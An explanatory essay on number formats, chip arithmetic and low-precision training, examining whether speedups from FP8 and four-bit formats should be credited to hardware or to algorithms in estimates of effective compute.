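# Attributing hardware-specific efficiency gains to algorithms or to hardware

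## Formats, operation counts and effective compute

Training and running a deep learning model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions. The cost of reaching a given model quality falls over time because manufacturers sell chips that do more arithmetic per dollar and researchers find methods that reach the same quality with less arithmetic. Studies of AI progress usually estimate the hardware and algorithmic gains separately and then multiply them. Some savings don't fit this scheme well because they need both a new chip and a new method. The main example is lower precision, which means computing with fewer bits per number.

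Suppose a developer trains its models on chips that compute in 16-bit numbers, then buys a newer chip with native support for an 8-bit format, meaning its circuits compute directly in that format and so perform more operations per second. Because 8-bit numbers are less precise, careless use of them can make the model worse or stop it learning at all. The developer's engineers adapt the training code until the model is about as good as before, and the cost of the run falls by a factor of 1.3. This saving depended on both the chip and the engineers, because their changes would have sped up training very little on the old chip, and the new circuits would have been no use to the developer without those changes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay on how estimates of AI progress may count some gains twice, outlines this case with a new chip, a more aggressive low-precision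 scheme and a 1.3-fold price reduction.

### How a format encodes a number

A floating-point format works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign. A group of exponent bits gives the power of two, and so the rough size of the number. The remaining bits, the mantissa, give its digits:

value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

S is the sign bit, E is the exponent bits read as a whole number, and M is the m mantissa bits read the same way. The bias is a constant that allows negative powers of two. For an e-bit exponent, it is normally 2^(e−1) − 1 (*A Power-Efficient Hardware Implementation of L-Mul*, 2024). The leading 1 is not stored because every number in this notation starts with it, except zero and a few very small values.

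FP32, the standard 32-bit format, has a sign bit, 8 exponent bits with a bias of 127, and 23 mantissa bits. For example, π is about 1.5708 × 2^1. The exponent 1 is stored as 1 + 127 = 128, and the mantissa bits store the fraction 0.5708 in steps of about one eight-millionth. The full pattern is 0 10000000 10010010000111111011011, which decodes to 3.1415927.

*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), by engineers at NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, proposed two FP8 encodings, E4M3 and E5M2, named after their counts of exponent and mantissa bits. π is 1.5708 × 2¹. E4M3 has a bias of 7, so it stores the exponent 1 as 8. Its three mantissa bits can express only eighths, so 0.5708 rounds to 5/8. The resulting pattern, 0 1000 101, represents 1.625 × 2, or 3.25, which is about 3.5 per cent too high. E5M2 can express only quarters, so it rounds π to 3.

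| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | π becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.1415927 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.140625 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 3.140625 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 3 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 3.25 |

Exponent bits set the range of a format and mantissa bits set its precision (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024, *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications*). The two 16-bit floating-point formats divide their bits differently. BF16 keeps the range of FP32 but has less precision. FP16 has three more mantissa bits than BF16 but a much lower maximum value. Integer formats such as INT8 have no exponent. INT8 holds the whole numbers from −128 to 127, and software multiplies them by a scale factor to recover the original values.

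A narrow range creates work for programmers. The number 1,000 does not fit into E4M3, and chips and software libraries handle it differently. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of formats with test values for each, records one convention that stores 448, the format's largest value, and another that stores a marker for "not a number". The governing specification permits both. Engineers mostly avoid the problem by rescaling values before rounding them, one of several techniques that make training work in few bits. Only some of this work carries over from one chip to the next, which is part of why it is hard to divide credit between algorithms and hardware.

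Researchers can test a low-precision method without a chip that supports it. Micikevicius and colleagues rounded values to FP8 and did the arithmetic in a 16-bit format, because few processors could compute in FP8 at the time and full emulation would have been far too slow. Such experiments can show whether a model still learns at that precision, but they cannot produce the speedup.

### Operations and speed

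Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication or addition. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The definition does not mention bits, so multiplying two FP32 numbers and multiplying two FP8 numbers each count as one operation, although the circuits for FP8 multiplication are much smaller.

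There are two ways to find out how many operations a training run took. One works from the model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, give the standard approximation for language models:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) active at each step and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Running the model forward on one token takes about 2N operations, roughly a multiplication and an addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice that. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 given by a detailed calculation.

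The other way works from the hardware:

training operations = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization

Peak speed is the number of operations per second listed on a chip's specification sheet for a given number format. NVIDIA's H100 has a peak of nearly 10^15 operations per second in FP16, and FP8 typically doubles this. Utilization is the share of the peak that a job achieves. Erben and colleagues put it between 20 and 60 per cent for language model training, because chips spend much of their time moving data through memory or waiting for an earlier calculation to finish. Realized speed is peak speed times utilization.

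The two routes should agree if the hardware formula uses the peak for the right format. If a developer moves a run from FP16 to FP8 and changes nothing else, 6ND does not change, while the hardware formula has a higher peak and a shorter time. An outsider who knows the chips and the dates but guesses the wrong format can be off by a factor of two. Where jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the shortest format, which they accept may overstate the total.

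In the case of the 1.3 saving, realized speed may have risen much less than peak speed. Suppose the old chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second in FP16 and reaches 40 per cent of it, or 4 × 10^14. The new chip rents for the same price and has a peak of 2 × 10^15 in FP8. If training costs 1.3 times less on the new chip, realized speed has risen to 5.2 × 10^14, and utilization has dropped to 26 per cent. Doubling the peak speed would produce a realized speedup of only 1.3 if 46 per cent of the original running time went twice as fast and the rest, such as communication between chips or steps that the engineers left in higher precision, did not speed up.

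The speedup from a lower-precision format can be much smaller than the increase in peak rate. Dongarra and colleagues describe a program that solves large systems of equations by doing its heaviest phase in FP16 and then correcting the errors in FP64, the 64-bit format that scientific computing generally requires. On NVIDIA's A100, the peak rate for matrix arithmetic is 16 times higher in FP16 than in FP64, but the program ran only 4.4 times faster than the version that used FP64 throughout.

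### Price-performance, algorithmic progress and effective compute

Hardware price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys in a stated number format. According to Dongarra and colleagues, NVIDIA's B200 can perform 40 trillion operations per second in FP64 and 2,250 trillion in FP16, so its price-performance is 56 times as high in FP16.

Converting the rate into operations per dollar also requires the chip's working life. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) multiplies a leading chip's speed by its lifetime in seconds and divides by a price of $5,000. The assumed lifetime is three years if chip speeds grow by 30 per cent a year, and twelve if they stop growing, because owners would then have less reason to replace their chips. For 2023 the result is about 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar.

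Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance, with hardware held constant. Hernandez and Brown (2020) set the standard way to measure it in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, as the fixed level. For each later model, they multiplied the operations per training image by the number of images in the data set and the number of passes through it needed to match AlexNet. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times fewer operations than AlexNet because it made eleven times fewer passes, though each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations.

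Counting operations is meant to remove the chip from the comparison, but Hernandez and Brown note that their measure also leaves out gains from lower-precision arithmetic and from using chips closer to their capacity. They could have measured cost in dollars, which is what a developer ultimately cares about, but a dollar figure mixes several causes. In DawnBench, a public contest, the cost of training one image classifier to a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60. Hernandez and Brown say that better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud services and higher utilization all contribute to a fall like this.

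Effective compute is physical compute (the number of operations the chips carry out) multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it is called "effective" because better software acts like a larger compute budget. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations, and would have needed 10^26 to do as well with its 2025 methods. The algorithmic gain is the ratio of the two, about 3.3, so the 2026 run has an effective compute of 10^26 operations in 2025 terms.

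Since physical compute is money spent times operations bought per dollar, three factors are enough:

**effective compute = dollars × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain**

In the Direct Approach model, the largest training run of 2023 costs $61 million, which buys about 2.4 × 10^25 physical operations at 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar. If algorithms then improved by a factor of two, the same money spent on the same chips would give an effective compute of about 4.9 × 10^25.

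Forecasters use figures like these to estimate when developers will be able to afford systems of a given capability, and Davidson uses them to examine whether AI that automates its own research could improve explosively. Economists use them to calibrate growth models or to measure the output of the AI industry, as *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) does for the United States. Regulators use only the physical operation count. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations.

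The factors are not fully independent even when precision plays no part, because some methods help more in larger runs. Davidson gives the example of mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token, which might save a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a very large one. The algorithmic gain then depends on the number of dollars in the first factor. This complicates extrapolating the factors separately, but the product for a given run is still correct as long as the gain refers to a run of that size.

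A worse problem arises if the same gain enters two factors, or none. The developer with the 8-bit chip spends as much as before and gets 1.3 times the effective compute. The total is the same whether the 1.3 goes into operations per dollar or into the algorithmic gain. The Direct Approach model counts it as a hardware gain, listing quantization (the use of fewer bits than a model had in training) under chip specialization. But if a hardware analyst records 1.3 because the new chip does more operations per dollar, and the developer's staff record 1.3 because they got 8-bit training to work, the product is 1.69. If the analyst uses the peak speed from the specification sheet instead, the product is 2.6. The gain can also be left out of both factors. If the analyst measures price-performance in FP16, and the new chip is no faster than the old one in that format, neither the hardware factor nor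 the operation count changes. The product then shows no gain, although the new chip cut the cost of the same training by almost a quarter.

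## Why chips compute faster with fewer bits

A chip has limited silicon area and power, so its speed depends on how much area and energy each operation takes. Narrow formats need less of both, because their circuits are smaller and each number takes fewer bytes to move. The chip gets the full speedup only in formats it supports natively.

### Multipliers, adders and wires

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit adds their exponents and multiplies their mantissas. Multiplying the mantissas takes most of the area because, as in long multiplication, the circuit multiplies every bit of one by every bit of the other and then adds up the partial results. An FP32 mantissa has 23 stored bits plus the leading 1, so multiplying two of them takes 24 × 24 = 576 bit products. FP16 needs 11 × 11 = 121, and the E4M3 version of FP8 needs 4 × 4 = 16. The area of a multiplier therefore grows roughly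 with the square of the mantissa width. An integer adder handles each bit position once, so its area grows in proportion to the width.

In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally gives figures for circuits made in an older 45-nanometre process. The energy figures come from a 2014 talk by the engineer Mark Horowitz.

| Operation | Area (square micrometres) | Energy (picojoules) |
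|---|---|---|
| FP32 multiply | 7,700 | 3.7 |
| FP16 multiply | 1,640 | 1.1 |
| FP32 add | 4,184 | 0.9 |
| FP16 add | 1,360 | 0.4 |
| 32-bit integer multiply | 3,495 | 3.1 |
| 8-bit integer multiply | 282 | 0.2 |
| 32-bit integer add | 137 | 0.1 |
| 8-bit integer add | 36 | 0.03 |

The FP32 multiplier is 4.7 times as large as the FP16 one, very close to the ratio of 576 to 121. Floating-point adders grow faster with bit width than integer adders because the circuit must shift one mantissa to align it with the other before adding them.

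Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which means repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. An FP32 multiplier and adder together take 11,884 square micrometres, so 84 pairs fit into a square millimetre. An FP16 pair takes 3,000, so 333 fit, about four times as many. The gain can be smaller in practice because rounding errors build up in a long sum, so designers may keep the running total in a wider format. An FP16 multiplier with an FP32 adder takes 5,824 square micrometres, so only about twice as many pairs fit as with FP32. An 8-bit integer multiplier with a 32-bit integer adder takes 419, so almost 2,400 pairs fit.

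Besides doing arithmetic, a chip has to move numbers along wires and in and out of memory, and the energy this takes falls only in proportion to the number of bits. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules, over 170 times the energy of an FP32 multiplication.

The memory of NVIDIA's H100 delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 1.7 trillion FP16 numbers or 3.35 trillion FP8 numbers. Peak arithmetic speed also doubles from FP16 to FP8, so in both formats the chip has to do about 590 operations per number fetched to reach peak speed. If FP8 doubled the arithmetic speed but its numbers still took up 16 bits in memory, many programs couldn't use the extra speed because the chip would be waiting for data.

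### What a tensor core does

Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. Dally puts the energy used by this overhead at 30 picojoules, compared with 1.5 for an FP16 multiplication and addition. If every multiply-add needs its own instruction, moving from FP32 to FP16 cuts the total energy from 34.6 picojoules to 31.5, or only 9 per cent.

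A tensor core spreads an instruction's overhead over many operations. According to NVIDIA, the core multiplies small matrices and accumulates the result in a single instruction. Each entry in the result is a sum of products, which pair the numbers in a row of one matrix with those in a column of the other. Dally gives 110 picojoules for the arithmetic in one such FP16 instruction, as much as about 70 separate multiply-adds. The overhead falls to about 0.4 picojoules per multiply-add, so most of the energy goes to the arithmetic itself, where fewer bits help. Narrow formats therefore help much more on a chip with matrix instructions.

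According to NVIDIA, the ordinary cores of its 2020 chip, the A100, reach 19.5 trillion operations per second in FP32 and 78 trillion in FP16, while the chip's tensor cores reach 312 trillion in FP16. The format and the tensor cores each contribute a factor of four to the total gain of 16.

The A100 also introduced TF32, a 19-bit format with the exponent range of FP32 and the mantissa width of FP16. TF32 multipliers can be as small as those for FP16, but the A100 performs 156 trillion TF32 operations per second, half its FP16 rate. This is probably because programs supply TF32 inputs as ordinary FP32 numbers, so each input still takes up 32 bits on its way into the core.

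### Formats without their own circuits

A program can emulate a narrow format that the chip does not support. It stores the numbers in that format, expands them to a wider one that the chip supports, multiplies them, and rounds the results if it needs them in the narrow format again. The multiplication runs at the speed of the wider format, and the conversions take extra time. The program still saves memory and moves fewer bytes, which can make it faster if it was waiting for data.

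A model stored in the four-bit format FP4 takes up about half the memory of one stored in FP8, but it multiplies no faster on an H100. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) lists how many multiply-adds one processing block does per clock tick. On Hopper, the H100's generation, the count is 2,048 in FP16 and 4,096 in FP8, with no entry for FP4. On Blackwell, the next generation, it is 4,096 in FP16, 8,192 in FP8 and 16,384 in FP4.

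Computing with fewer bits can be slower if the chip lacks fast circuits for the format. The tensor cores of the V100, from 2017, accepted only FP16, according to slides from ALCF (2021), a US supercomputing centre. Wccftech lists the V100's peak as 125 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 62 trillion in INT8. NVIDIA added fast INT8 circuits to the A100 and kept them for two generations, then largely dropped them from Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 revision of Blackwell. Lockwood, in reference notes on the chip, lists 165 trillion operations per second in INT8 and 5,000 trillion in FP8, which is about 30 times faster with the same number of bits. A developer who had spent months adapting a model to INT8 would have to redo some of that work to benefit from the new chip.

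### Peak speeds by chip and format

The table gives peak speeds in trillions of operations per second. The P100 figure comes from Epoch AI, and most of the others come from NVIDIA's specifications. None of the figures includes operations that the chip skips.

| Chip | Year | FP32 | TF32 | FP16 | INT8 | FP8 | Four-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 11 | – | 21 | – | – | – |
| V100 | 2017 | 15.7 | – | 125 | 62 | – | – |
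| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 156 | 312 | 624 | – | 1,248 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 495 | 990 | 1,979 | 1,979 | – |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2024 | 80 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 2025 | 80 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 165 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 130 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

The FP32 figures are for ordinary cores, and so is the P100's FP16 figure, because that chip had no tensor cores. The four-bit format is INT4 on the A100 and NVFP4 on the later chips. The B200, a Blackwell chip for standard servers, draws less power than the GB200 version and is about 10% slower.

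NVFP4 is FP4 with scale factors built in. Every block of 16 numbers shares one FP8 scale factor, which the tensor core applies in hardware, and the whole matrix shares another in FP32. A block takes 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per number, so FP8 needs about 1.8 times as much memory as NVFP4, rather than twice as much. Engineers used to do this kind of rescaling entirely in software, so NVFP4 moves part of an existing method into the chip.

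The H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in FP16 and about twice as many in INT8 or FP8. Blackwell's speed also doubles each time the format halves in width, so its peak speed multiplied by the bit width, a measure known as bit-operations, is the same in FP16, FP8 and FP4. Rubin, however, is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in FP16, because NVIDIA put much more of the new arithmetic capacity into the narrow formats. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a conference report, mentions dedicated silicon for low-precision operations.

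As a result, the rate of hardware progress depends heavily on the format. From Blackwell to Rubin, peak speed rose by a factor of 1.6 in FP16 and 3.5 in FP8. From the P100 to Rubin, it rose about 12-fold in FP32 and 190-fold in FP16. Measured in each chip's fastest format, it rose from 21 to 35,000, a factor of nearly 1,700. A developer who keeps using the old methods gets only the gain within a fixed format.

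### Headline figures that assume sparsity

NVIDIA's best-known figure for Rubin is 50 petaflops, while the table lists 35. NVIDIA calls the 50 a "sparse specification" for inference (running a finished model) and gives 35 as the dense figure for training.

Sparsity means some of the numbers in a matrix are zero, so the chip can skip multiplying by them. In the 2:4 scheme that NVIDIA uses, at most two of every four neighbouring numbers are nonzero. The chip does the work of four multiplications in the time of two, but a dense matrix gets no speedup. The chip's specification for sparse performance counts all four multiplications, including the ones it skips.

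On the A100 and H100, developers could get the extra speed by pruning a model, which means setting many of its weights to zero and often retraining it to recover the lost accuracy. Rubin can create the zeros while the model runs. NVIDIA gives the example of attention, the step in which a language model scores how relevant each token is to the others. The chip computes all the scores, compresses them to the 2:4 form and uses only the remaining scores in the next steps. ServeTheHome reports that users turn the feature on with a flag and that, according to NVIDIA, most models need no changes. NVIDIA also showed benchmark results close to those of dense runs.

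The gain still depends on the workload, because dropping scores is safe only if they are close to zero, and many steps of a model stay dense. The compression is also partly algorithmic, since a program has to decide where to approximate. A hardware trend based on 50 petaflops would count that approximation as if the chip had done the full calculation.

Sparse figures can understate a newer chip's improvement. Blackwell's headline speed was 20 petaflops, twice its dense speed. From Blackwell to Rubin, the headline speed rises by a factor of 2.5, while the dense speed rises by a factor of 3.5.

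NVIDIA says Blackwell Ultra is 7.5 times as fast as the H100, but that figure compares 15 petaflops in NVFP4, a four-bit format, with 2 petaflops in FP8, an eight-bit one. In FP8, Blackwell Ultra is 2.5 times as fast. It has two pieces of silicon to the H100's one, so the 7.5 is the product of 2 from the second piece, 1.25 from faster FP8 arithmetic on each piece, and 3 from the change of format. A developer gets the factor of 3 only if their model works in four bits.

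### How much of the gain comes from formats

Epoch AI compares each chip's speed in narrow formats with its own speed in FP32 on ordinary cores. On average, TF32 is about 6 times as fast, FP16 on tensor cores 11 times and INT8 on tensor cores 13 times. FP32 speed doubles about every 2.3 years, so an 11-fold gain equals about eight years of ordinary hardware progress. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) put the FP16 average at 8 times.

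These averages compare a narrow format on a tensor core with a wide one on an ordinary core, so they include the gain from matrix instructions as well as from fewer bits. Epoch AI also credits data compression and the removal of unnecessary buffers. Without the tensor cores, the A100's 16-fold gain in FP16 would drop to fourfold. Epoch AI's extreme example, that the H100 is 59 times as fast in INT8 as in FP32, needs correcting because it matches the sparse specification. The dense ratio is about 30, the figure in the 2023 analysis.

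Epoch AI states that these improvements account for "about half" of the overall performance gain since their introduction. Because the gains multiply, such a share is best measured on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of four counts twice as much as a factor of two. The share is similar for NVIDIA's chips. Peak speed rose about 90-fold from the P100 in FP32 to the H100 in FP16. FP32 speed alone rose sixfold, and the H100's tensor cores in FP16 add a factor of 15, which is about 60 per cent of the total gain on the logarithmic scale.

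Dally breaks down the gain over a longer period. His chart shows inference speed rising from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X in 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100 in 2022, a factor of about 1,000. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) later updated the breakdown to include Blackwell. The logarithmic shares below are calculated from his factors.

| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | Share | K20X to Blackwell |
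|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 13% | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 |
| Larger chip area | – | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 100% | 4,800 |

"Complex instructions" are mainly the matrix instructions of tensor cores. The manufacturing process contributes little to chip speed by comparison.

The 1,000-fold gain depends on treating different operations as equal. The chart's axis refers to INT8, but the K20X figure is its FP32 speed, and the H100 figure is its INT8 speed with sparsity. When both chips are measured in FP32, the gain is 17-fold. The remaining factor of 59 is the H100's sparse INT8 speed divided by its FP32 speed.

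This conflicts with Dally's division, which credits formats, instructions and sparsity with a gain of 16 × 12.5 × 2 = 400, not 59. His process factor is 2.5, while FP32 speed rose 17-fold. The 2023 list has no separate factor for larger chips, higher power or other design changes, so its other factors must include their effects. The split is best read as a rough engineering estimate, but it does support the broad point that number formats were one of the two largest sources of the gain.

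Dally puts number formats entirely under hardware and counts gains in "model efficiency" in addition to the 1,000. That is natural for the chief scientist of a company that sells the chips, and specification sheets do the same. But an eight-bit operation on the H100 can replace a 32-bit one on the K20X only if the model still works, and that often takes methods that are not part of the chip. Tirumala and Wong, who also work for NVIDIA, report that a language model with 340 billion parameters scored 81.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, both in BF16 and after conversion to FP4. They attribute this to the joint design of hardware, software and algorithms.

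## Training at low precision

It is harder to train a model at low precision than to run one. A training run corrects the weights tens or hundreds of thousands of times, and each correction may be thousands of times smaller than the weight it changes. If the format rounds these corrections to zero, the chip runs faster but the model stops learning. Over the past decade researchers have found ways to prevent this in 16 bits, then in 8 and now in 4, and these methods are the algorithmic part of the joint gain.

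### FP16 training

The forward pass of a training step computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The backward pass computes a gradient for every weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights.

In 2017 most developers did all of this in FP32. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, moved most of the work to FP16 without losing accuracy. One step of their method goes as follows:

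1. Keep a master copy of the weights in FP32 and round it to FP16 for the step.
2. Run the forward pass in FP16, but add up long sums of products in FP32.
3. Multiply the loss by a constant, such as 1,024.
4. Run the backward pass in FP16. By the chain rule, every gradient comes out 1,024 times larger.
5. Convert the gradients to FP32, divide them by 1,024 and use them to update the master copy.

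The master copy matters because FP16 is coarse compared with a typical update. Just above 1, FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart. If a weight is 1 and each update is 0.0001, FP16 rounds the sum back to 1 at every step. The FP32 copy reaches 1.0005 after five steps, and the FP16 weight then moves to 1.00098. Narang and colleagues saw an 80 per cent relative loss of accuracy when they trained a Mandarin speech recognizer without the master copy.

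Loss scaling multiplies the loss by a constant to keep small gradients from underflowing, or rounding to zero. The smallest positive number in FP16 is 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8. A gradient of 10^−8 is less than half of that, so it underflows. With a scale of 1,024, the gradient becomes 1.024 × 10^−5, which FP16 stores as 1.0252 × 10^−5. Dividing by 1,024 in FP32 gives 1.0012 × 10^−8, about 0.1 per cent off.

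Some models need loss scaling much more than others. Narang and colleagues matched FP32 accuracy on six image classifiers without it, but the object detector SSD failed to train until they scaled its loss by 8. A large language model of the time needed a factor of 128. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) has an example in which every gradient in a network's first layer underflows without scaling, and more than a third still underflow with a factor of 65,536. Training software therefore adjusts the factor during the run, raising it until a gradient overflows and then lowering it.

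On the V100, the first NVIDIA chip with tensor cores, mixed precision made individual operations two to six times faster than FP32 when arithmetic or memory was the bottleneck. Narang and colleagues left the speed of whole training runs for later work. They trained their speech models on older chips without tensor cores, emulating the mixed-precision arithmetic, and the models were slightly more accurate than those trained in FP32.

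### BF16 and FP8

BF16 makes loss scaling unnecessary, because it has the same exponent range as FP32 and can hold a gradient of 10^−8 directly. Once chips supported BF16, developers could drop a software step that FP16 training had needed, so part of the method in effect moved into the number format. They still keep FP32 master weights, because BF16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, farther apart than in FP16.

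Range is a problem again in FP8. Micikevicius and colleagues recommend E4M3 for weights and activations (the values passed between layers) and E5M2, which has a wider range, for gradients. *FP8-LM* (2023), an early study of language model training in FP8, calls loss of range the primary challenge and loss of precision another significant hurdle. The encoding was also unsettled at first. *Unit Scaling* (2023) lists two proposals from 2022 whose exponents differ by one, so the same eight bits can represent values a factor of two apart.

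The simplest way to rescale numbers for FP8 uses one scale factor for a whole tensor, meaning a matrix or larger array of numbers, but then a single outlier can cause small values to be lost. If the largest activation in a tensor is 1,000, scaling it down to 448, the E4M3 maximum, means multiplying everything by 0.448, and every value originally below about 0.002 rounds to zero. If each block of 128 numbers has its own factor, only the block with the outlier loses its small values.

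The Chinese company DeepSeek used block factors to train DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 language model with 671 billion parameters, on Hopper chips. Each run of 128 consecutive activations or gradients shares a factor, and so does each 128 × 128 tile of weights. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) credits DeepSeek with introducing this recipe and validating it at scale.

Luo and colleagues used the same block sizes to train Puro-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The run cost less than $6,900 on RTX 5090s, consumer graphics cards of the Blackwell generation. Blackwell natively supports block factors that are powers of two, so the cards handle part of DeepSeek's scheme in hardware. The matrix multiplications in the model's linear layers run in FP8 from the first training step, while attention, the output layer and the stored weights stay in BF16 or FP32.

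To measure how FP8 affects quality, Luo and colleagues trained models of five sizes in both FP8 and BF16. FP8 raised the loss on held-out text by 0.0031 to 0.0039. According to their fitted curve, an FP8 run does as well as a BF16 run that uses 98 per cent as much compute. FP8 training ran 1.36 times as fast on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, so the net gain was 1.34. This is close to the 1.3 for the hypothetical developer with the 8-bit chip.

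### Four-bit training

E2M1, the four-bit element format on current chips, can represent only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), with either sign, so accuracy depends heavily on the scale factors that multiply them. MXFP4, an open industry format, has one scale factor for every 32 numbers, and each factor must be a power of two. NVFP4 has one for every 16, and its factors can also take values between powers of two.

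Suppose the largest number in a block is 6.5. MXFP4 needs a scale factor of 2 to avoid clipping it, so 6.5 becomes 3 × 2 = 6. The codes 4 and 6 then go unused, and a small value such as 0.4 rounds to zero. NVFP4 can use a scale factor of 1.125, which rounds 6.5 to 6.75 and 0.4 to 0.56.

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) combines the NVFP4 format with four techniques. One keeps about 15 per cent of the linear layers, mostly those at the end of the network, in higher precision. When NVIDIA's researchers put every linear layer into four bits, training diverged, meaning that the loss began to rise.

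The model uses its weights row by row in the forward pass and column by column in the backward pass. If software chooses scale factors along rows for the forward pass and along columns for the backward pass, the two passes round the same weights differently. NVIDIA avoids this by using one scale factor for each 16 × 16 tile of weights.

Gradients are rounded stochastically. A gradient of 2.25 lies between the codes 2 and 3, and ordinary rounding would turn it into 2 every time, so the error would build up over many steps. Stochastic rounding gives 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the average is 2.25.

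The last technique, the random Hadamard transform, spreads outliers by adding and subtracting the numbers in a block. For example, the block 8, 0, 0, 0 becomes 4, 4, 4, 4, which E2M1 can represent exactly. The software applies the same transform to both inputs of a matrix multiplication, and in exact arithmetic the two transforms cancel out. NVIDIA uses it only when computing weight gradients in the backward pass.

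NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in this way and compared it with an FP8 run. The loss stayed within 1 per cent of the FP8 loss for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5 per cent above it. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were almost identical, at 62.58 and 62.62 per cent. Coding scores were lower, at 56.7 against 59.5 per cent, a gap NVIDIA suspects is noise. Removing any one of the techniques made the loss worse. NVIDIA was studying accuracy and did not try to optimize speed.

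Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined newer techniques with this recipe and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. With their best recipe, the final loss was less than 1.2 per cent above the BF16 loss for an 8-billion-parameter model, and less than 0.81 per cent above it for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The smaller model still diverged after 300 billion tokens if every layer was in four bits. Weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Finding a good method therefore takes long and expensive experiments, and a chip's price does not include their cost.

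The newest results come from much larger models. NVIDIA pretrained the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) in NVFP4 from start to finish. When its engineers tried switching to MXFP8, an 8-bit block format, after 19 trillion tokens, the loss improved but scores on test tasks didn't. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, that NVIDIA pretrained on 20 trillion tokens with the same recipe. NVIDIA kept the last 16 layers, the attention projections, the embeddings and a few other parts in higher precision.

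A second full run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA saved copies of the Ultra model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. On average the NVFP4 loss was less than 0.4 per cent above that of the BF16 copies. This is encouraging but not a full comparison, because the copies started from weights already trained in four bits for trillions of tokens. Training also became unstable at one point, and switching to BF16 did not help, so low precision was probably not the cause.

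### Peak and realized speedups

FP8 has twice the peak speed of BF16, but Luo and colleagues got a speedup of only 1.36 times. Part of the shortfall comes from operations that stay in BF16, since by their count 72 per cent run in FP8. If those took half as long and nothing else changed, the run would be 1 / (0.28 + 0.72 / 2) = 1.56 times as fast. With the same share of operations in a four-bit format that has four times the peak speed of BF16, the speedup would be 2.2 times, and with an infinitely fast format it would be 3.6 times.

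The drop from 1.56 to 1.36 has other causes. Low-precision training adds work because the chip has to find scale factors and round the inputs before each multiplication. Luo and colleagues also found that FP8 multiplications finish so quickly that memory becomes the bottleneck more often. They had to choose the batch size on each card carefully to keep the tensor cores busy.

Communication between chips adds to the problem in larger clusters. When Luo and colleagues went from 24 cards to 96 without increasing the total batch, the rate per card fell from 238 to 192 trillion operations per second, because synchronizing the gradients took up more of each step. FP8 arithmetic does not speed up this synchronization. NVIDIA's four-bit recipe also keeps the gradients that chips exchange in FP32.

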